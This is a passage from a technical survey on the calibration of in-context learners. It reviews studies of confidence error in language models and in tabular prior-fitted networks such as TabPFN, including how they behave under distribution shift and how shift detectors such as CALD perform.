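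Both kinds of model are usually transformers, which combine the examples through attention. For each example $i$, an attention layer computes a score $s_i$ for its relevance to the query and gives it the weight

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

This is the softmax again, so the weights sum to one even if every example is irrelevant. Suppose one layer classifies a query at $x$ by weighting two labelled examples, at −1 and +1, and each example's score is twice the product of its position and the query's. The example at +1 then gets a weight of $\sigma(4x)$. This equals the prototypical network's confidence in the earlier example, and it rises towards 1 as the query moves away from both examples in the positive direction.

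Real transformers have many layers and can learn to behave differently. But nothing in their design makes confidence fall with distance, so confidence will fall only if training rewards it.

### The first few examples in a prompt

An early study of in-context calibration came from Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning*. They tested Meta's LLaMA models, now several generations old, with 7 to 30 billion parameters. The tasks included classifying text and answering questions that require reasoning. For each query they drew up to eight random examples from the training set, and they repeated each experiment ten times. These are accuracy and ECE for the largest model:

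| Task | No examples | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 60.7% / 8.3% | 93.0% / 16.3% | 94.0% / 13.9% | 96.4% / 11.2% | 96.4% / 8.0% |
| Science questions (OpenBook QA) | 38.6% / 3.6% | 56.1% / 23.1% | 60.4% / 25.5% | 64.8% / 20.6% | 66.2% / 19.1% |
| Textual inference (CB) | 50.0% / 6.9% | 69.6% / 31.2% | 78.9% / 21.6% | 81.4% / 19.2% | 79.6% / 18.1% |
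| News topics (AGNews) | 37.0% / 26.1% | 83.0% / 4.3% | 81.7% / 4.9% | 82.1% / 4.9% | 85.5% / 4.7% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that when a prompt has fewer than four examples, adding more raises both accuracy and calibration error. For this model, most of the rise in calibration error comes with the first one or two examples, but on news topics calibration error falls.

The film reviews also don't fit the usual pattern of overconfidence. With one example, the model misclassifies only 7.0% of them, so most of the 16.3% ECE must come from underconfidence. That example raised accuracy by 32 points, and confidence seems to have risen by less.

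Adding examples that contain no new information can make a classifier less accurate and worse calibrated. With one example, the smallest LLaMA had an accuracy of 74.0% and an ECE of 9.8% on film reviews. In one version of a test that repeated the same example, eight copies lowered accuracy to 60.7% and raised ECE to 21.9%.

A fitted temperature did little to improve calibration. For LLaMA-2 with one film review as an example in the prompt, it lowered ECE from 22.3% to 19.7%. Scaling-binning, which fits a curve to the confidences and then replaces each one with the average in its bin, lowered ECE to 0.7%. Both methods need labelled data beyond the prompt.

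### In-context learning against fine-tuning

*Large Language Models are Miscalibrated In-Context Learners* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compares in-context learning with fine-tuning on small samples of seven datasets, using Flan-T5-large, a language model already trained to follow instructions. Its ECE figures are hard to accept, and the log score is a safer guide. The paper reports an ECE of about 0.91 on film reviews, where accuracy is 95%. With two classes, confidence is at least 0.5, so an ECE that high is impossible at that accuracy.

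| Dataset | Task score, in-context | Task score, fine-tuned | Log score, in-context | Log score, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 classes | 95.2 | 95.6 | 0.135 | 0.271 |
| Film reviews, 5 classes | 37.6 | 47.1 | 1.226 | 2.339 |
| User intents (NLU++) | 40.1 | 80.8 | 0.214 | 0.084 |
| Party manifestos | 13.0 | 37.6 | 3.942 | 2.026 |

(The fine-tuned model here also receives examples in its prompt. A lower log score is better.)

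Fine-tuning doubled the log score on two-class film reviews while barely changing the labels, so the model became much more certain of its mistakes. Li and colleagues suspect that Flan-T5 had already been trained on this dataset, so fine-tuning taught it little except to be more confident. On user intents and manifestos, which they believe were new to the model, fine-tuning improved both the labels and the log score. They recommend fine-tuning for datasets the model hasn't seen and in-context learning with a correction for those it has. The five-class reviews complicate this advice, because fine-tuning improved the labels there but made the log score much worse.

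### The prompt as a calibration set

A language model processes its prompt from left to right, so it predicts each example's label before it reaches that label. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, use these predictions in place of the calibration set that a few-shot task lacks. A prompt with 20 examples gives 20 predictions with known answers, though the early ones are based on few examples.

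Their calibrator, CalibFormer, is a small transformer. At each position it receives the model's two highest class probabilities, whether the previous prediction was right, and how much probability the previous true label got. From this record it predicts the chance that the model will label the query correctly. Dhar and colleagues trained it on three language models and ten tasks, then tested it on other models and tasks. The table gives a smoothed version of ECE, averaged over eight tasks (four for Gemini):

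| Model | Random examples | Examples similar to the query | Random, with fitted temperature | Random, with CalibFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 25.7% | 18.3% | 9.1% | 7.2% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 20.9% | 18.0% | 7.6% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.2% | 8.3% | 7.3% | 4.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 12.2% | 10.2% | 8.2% | 4.5% |

The fitted temperature uses the same predictions inside the prompt and removes much of the error by itself. This result is more encouraging than the 2023 one, although the models and tasks differ.

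CalibFormer has no direct information about how far a query is from the examples in its prompt. When Dhar and colleagues added embeddings of the inputs, ECE on new tasks rose from 5.4% to 8.5%, apparently because the calibrator memorised its training domains. Without embeddings, two queries with the same top probabilities get the same corrected confidence after the same prompt, even if only one resembles the examples. The record of past predictions only helps if the model is about as reliable on the query as it was on the examples.

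### Queries from another domain

Of these results, the comparison between random and similar examples comes closest to testing how the distance between the examples and the query affects calibration. All four models were better calibrated, on average, when the examples resembled the query. But similar examples probably also raise accuracy, which lowers ECE in an overconfident model even if its confidence stays the same. Both sets of examples also come from the same dataset as the query, so the comparison doesn't test a shift between datasets.

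A direct test would take examples from one domain and queries from another, then measure whether confidence falls as much as accuracy does. An arXiv search found no such tests, though some may exist.

In related work, the domain changes between training and testing rather than between the prompt and the query. *CALIBER* (2026) trains language models to report confidence before and after they reason about a mathematics problem. On the general question sets GPQA and TriviaQA, its ECE was lower than that of the strongest method that reports confidence once. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) fits a calibrator on some languages and tests it on others, where its ECE was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the raw token probabilities. Both results suggest that a learned correction can still improve calibration when the domain changes.

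### Good averages over bad subjects

A language model can be well calibrated on a broad test but badly calibrated for every individual user. *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* tested LLaMA-65B on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The model's ECE was lower on all the questions combined than on most of the individual subjects, because overconfidence and underconfidence cancelled out, as they do when few-shot episodes are pooled. In one group of five subjects, the combined ECE was 0.02, but the ECE on virology was 250% higher.

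The proposed remedy is a second model that takes 20 unlabelled questions from a user's subject and predicts a precision curve $f$, where $f(c)$ is the accuracy on questions with confidence above $c$. Its training data are 20,000 artificial mixtures of subjects, such as 80% biology and 20% history, for which the true curve is known. The curve also gives the accuracy within any band of confidence. If 100 questions have a confidence above 0.5 and 80% of those answers are right, and 40 have a confidence above 0.9 and 95% are right, then the accuracy between 0.5 and 0.9 is

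$$\frac{100 \times 0.80 - 40 \times 0.95}{100 - 40} = 0.70.$$

In one test, the method was used to set a threshold above which at least 90% of answers from Google's PaLM2-Large would be right. It met this target for 85% of the mixtures, compared with 64% for a single curve fitted to all the questions. The higher success rate came partly from stricter thresholds, which kept 80% of the right answers instead of 88%.

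A hospital could easily supply unlabelled queries, but training the second model takes labelled questions from many related domains. The correction also applies to a whole subject, so it wouldn't treat one unusual question differently.

### Bayesian prediction on artificial tables

TabPFN belongs to a family called prior-fitted networks. Their developers write a program that generates millions of artificial tasks, each with a rule $\theta$ that connects inputs to labels. For each task, the network receives a support set $D$ and predicts the labels of some queries. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, give the prediction that this training aims for:

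$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta.$$

This is the exact Bayesian answer, which averages over all the rules in proportion to how well they explain the support set. Training approaches it because the average log score of a network $q$ splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log q(y \mid x, D)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[H(p)\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\bigr].$$

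The entropy $H(p)$ doesn't depend on the network, so minimising the loss minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$, which is zero only if the network's prediction equals the Bayesian one.

A prior-fitted network's calibration guarantee holds on average over the artificial tasks it was trained on. Suppose that in 90% of the artificial tasks where risk rises with age, it keeps rising beyond the oldest patient in the support set. If everyone in the support set is younger than 90, the Bayesian confidence that risk is still rising at 90 is then about 0.9. If this happens in only 60% of comparable real tasks, that confidence is 30 percentage points too high. Gaussian processes with an RBF kernel return to their prior far from the data, but a prior-fitted network does so only if it learns to from the artificial tasks.

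Even for tasks that match the artificial ones, the network may not have learned the Bayesian answer far from the support set. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the generator draws the support set and queries from the same distribution. For a column of continuous values and $n$ support rows, the chance that a query falls outside the support rows' range is $2/(n+1)$. That is 7.7% with 25 rows and 0.2% with 1,000. Most of those queries fall only just outside, so errors much farther out hardly affect the training loss.

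These are separate failures, since a task can be unfamiliar even when its queries closely resemble its examples. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) also distinguishes new inputs from new tasks.

Berti-Equille (2026), in *Model-Aware Data Cleaning for Tabular Foundation Models*, uses "prior mismatch" to mean the gap between a real table and the artificial tables used to train the model. She measures it for each column as the average distance its values would have to move to match the artificial distribution, divided by the column's standard deviation. The measure ignores labels and relations between columns, so two tables with opposite rules for assigning labels could have the same mismatch. Her learned method for cleaning up missing values and outliers left TabPFN's ECE essentially unchanged.

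### TabPFN as a few-shot classifier

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data*, tested whether calibration learned from artificial tables carries over to embeddings of images, text and audio. They compressed the embeddings to fewer dimensions and compared TabPFN with eight standard classifiers over 22,820 episodes. TabPFN had the best average rank on both ECE and the log score. These results, which include a similar model called TabICL, are for ten classes with 100 examples each:

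| Classifier | Accuracy | ECE | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN 2.5 | 90.5% | 3.1% | 0.287 |
| TabICL 2 | 91.3% | 1.9% | 0.254 |
| Nearest neighbours | 84.8% | 3.7% | 1.727 |
| Logistic regression | 88.9% | 6.9% | 0.581 |
| Linear support vector machine | 88.5% | 8.8% | 0.399 |

Nearest neighbours has a poor log score because it gives zero probability to any class absent from the five closest examples, a problem ECE doesn't capture. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE of the standard classifiers to that of uncorrected TabPFN, but TabPFN still had better accuracy and a better log score.

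A thousand labelled examples is a large support set. With five examples per class, TabPFN's average accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 78.7% for logistic regression. TabPFN had the lowest ECE of all the classifiers only with at least 20 examples per class. Zhang and colleagues also restrict their conclusions to queries from the same distribution as the examples.

### Tabular models under shift

There is little evidence on how well calibrated tabular models are under shift. Tanna, Seth and colleagues (2025), who built a software library for these models, write that the models' behaviour under shift is "not yet fully characterized". Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 result in which TabPFN stayed better calibrated than XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, as data changed over time.

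*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on three shifts. In one, the models were given examples of American voters from outside the South and had to predict turnout in the South. AUROC, which measures how well a model separates the two classes, fell by 0.003 to 0.060, depending on the shift. These losses are modest, but AUROC doesn't measure whether the models became overconfident.

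Nguyen and colleagues try to detect shifts that reduce accuracy. Their method, CALD, requires a labelled "anchor" set from the familiar distribution as well as the support set. It briefly trains the last part of the network to label the anchor set correctly and, at the same time, to disagree with its own original predictions on a new, unlabelled batch. The loss is

$$L = L_{\text{anchor}} + L_{\text{disagree}},$$

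where $L_{\text{disagree}}$ is small when the batch's originally predicted classes get little probability. If the new batch resembles the anchor set, the two aims conflict and the anchor loss stays high. If the batch lies elsewhere, the network can satisfy both, so the anchor loss falls. CALD therefore raises an alarm when the anchor loss is unusually low compared with 50 trial runs on familiar batches.

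The 14 datasets include seven ordinary tables, such as medical and credit records, and seven sets of image or text embeddings. Nguyen and colleagues call a shift harmful if it lowers accuracy by more than 4.8 points, which divides the datasets equally. Averaging their results over each half gives these alarm rates:

| Detector | Harmful shifts | Harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 43% |
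| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| Plain confidence | 95% | 55% |
| GradOrth (based on gradients) | 76% | 36% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 65% | 39% |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 86% | 86% |

Nearest-neighbour distance raised alarms as often on harmless shifts as on harmful ones, which illustrates the objection that distance doesn't measure harm. CALD has a similar weakness. On artificial data, it rarely raised alarms for a small harmless shift in the inputs, but it did for larger harmless shifts.

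Nguyen and colleagues claim that CALD offers the best trade-off between catching harmful shifts and avoiding false alarms. Their results with TabICL reasonably support this, but with TabPFN, GradOrth caught as many harmful shifts and gave fewer false alarms. They also chose CALD's learning rate for these results using data known to be shifted, although they report similar average detection with a fixed rate. Their proof that the anchor loss falls under shift requires a condition that failed on all ten datasets where they checked it, so the support for CALD comes from the experiments.

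Plain confidence detected harmful shifts as often as the better version of CALD, so confidence in these models usually changes when accuracy drops, though their design doesn't guarantee it. But a detector only needs the confidences in a batch to be unusual, so the result doesn't show that they fall by the right amount.

CALD would only partly protect the hospital. The experiments used batches of 128 queries, so an alarm wouldn't identify which scan to distrust. The anchor set would need labelled scans beyond the 25 in the support set. Nguyen and colleagues also say the method doesn't cover inputs from unknown classes, which excludes the sixth condition.
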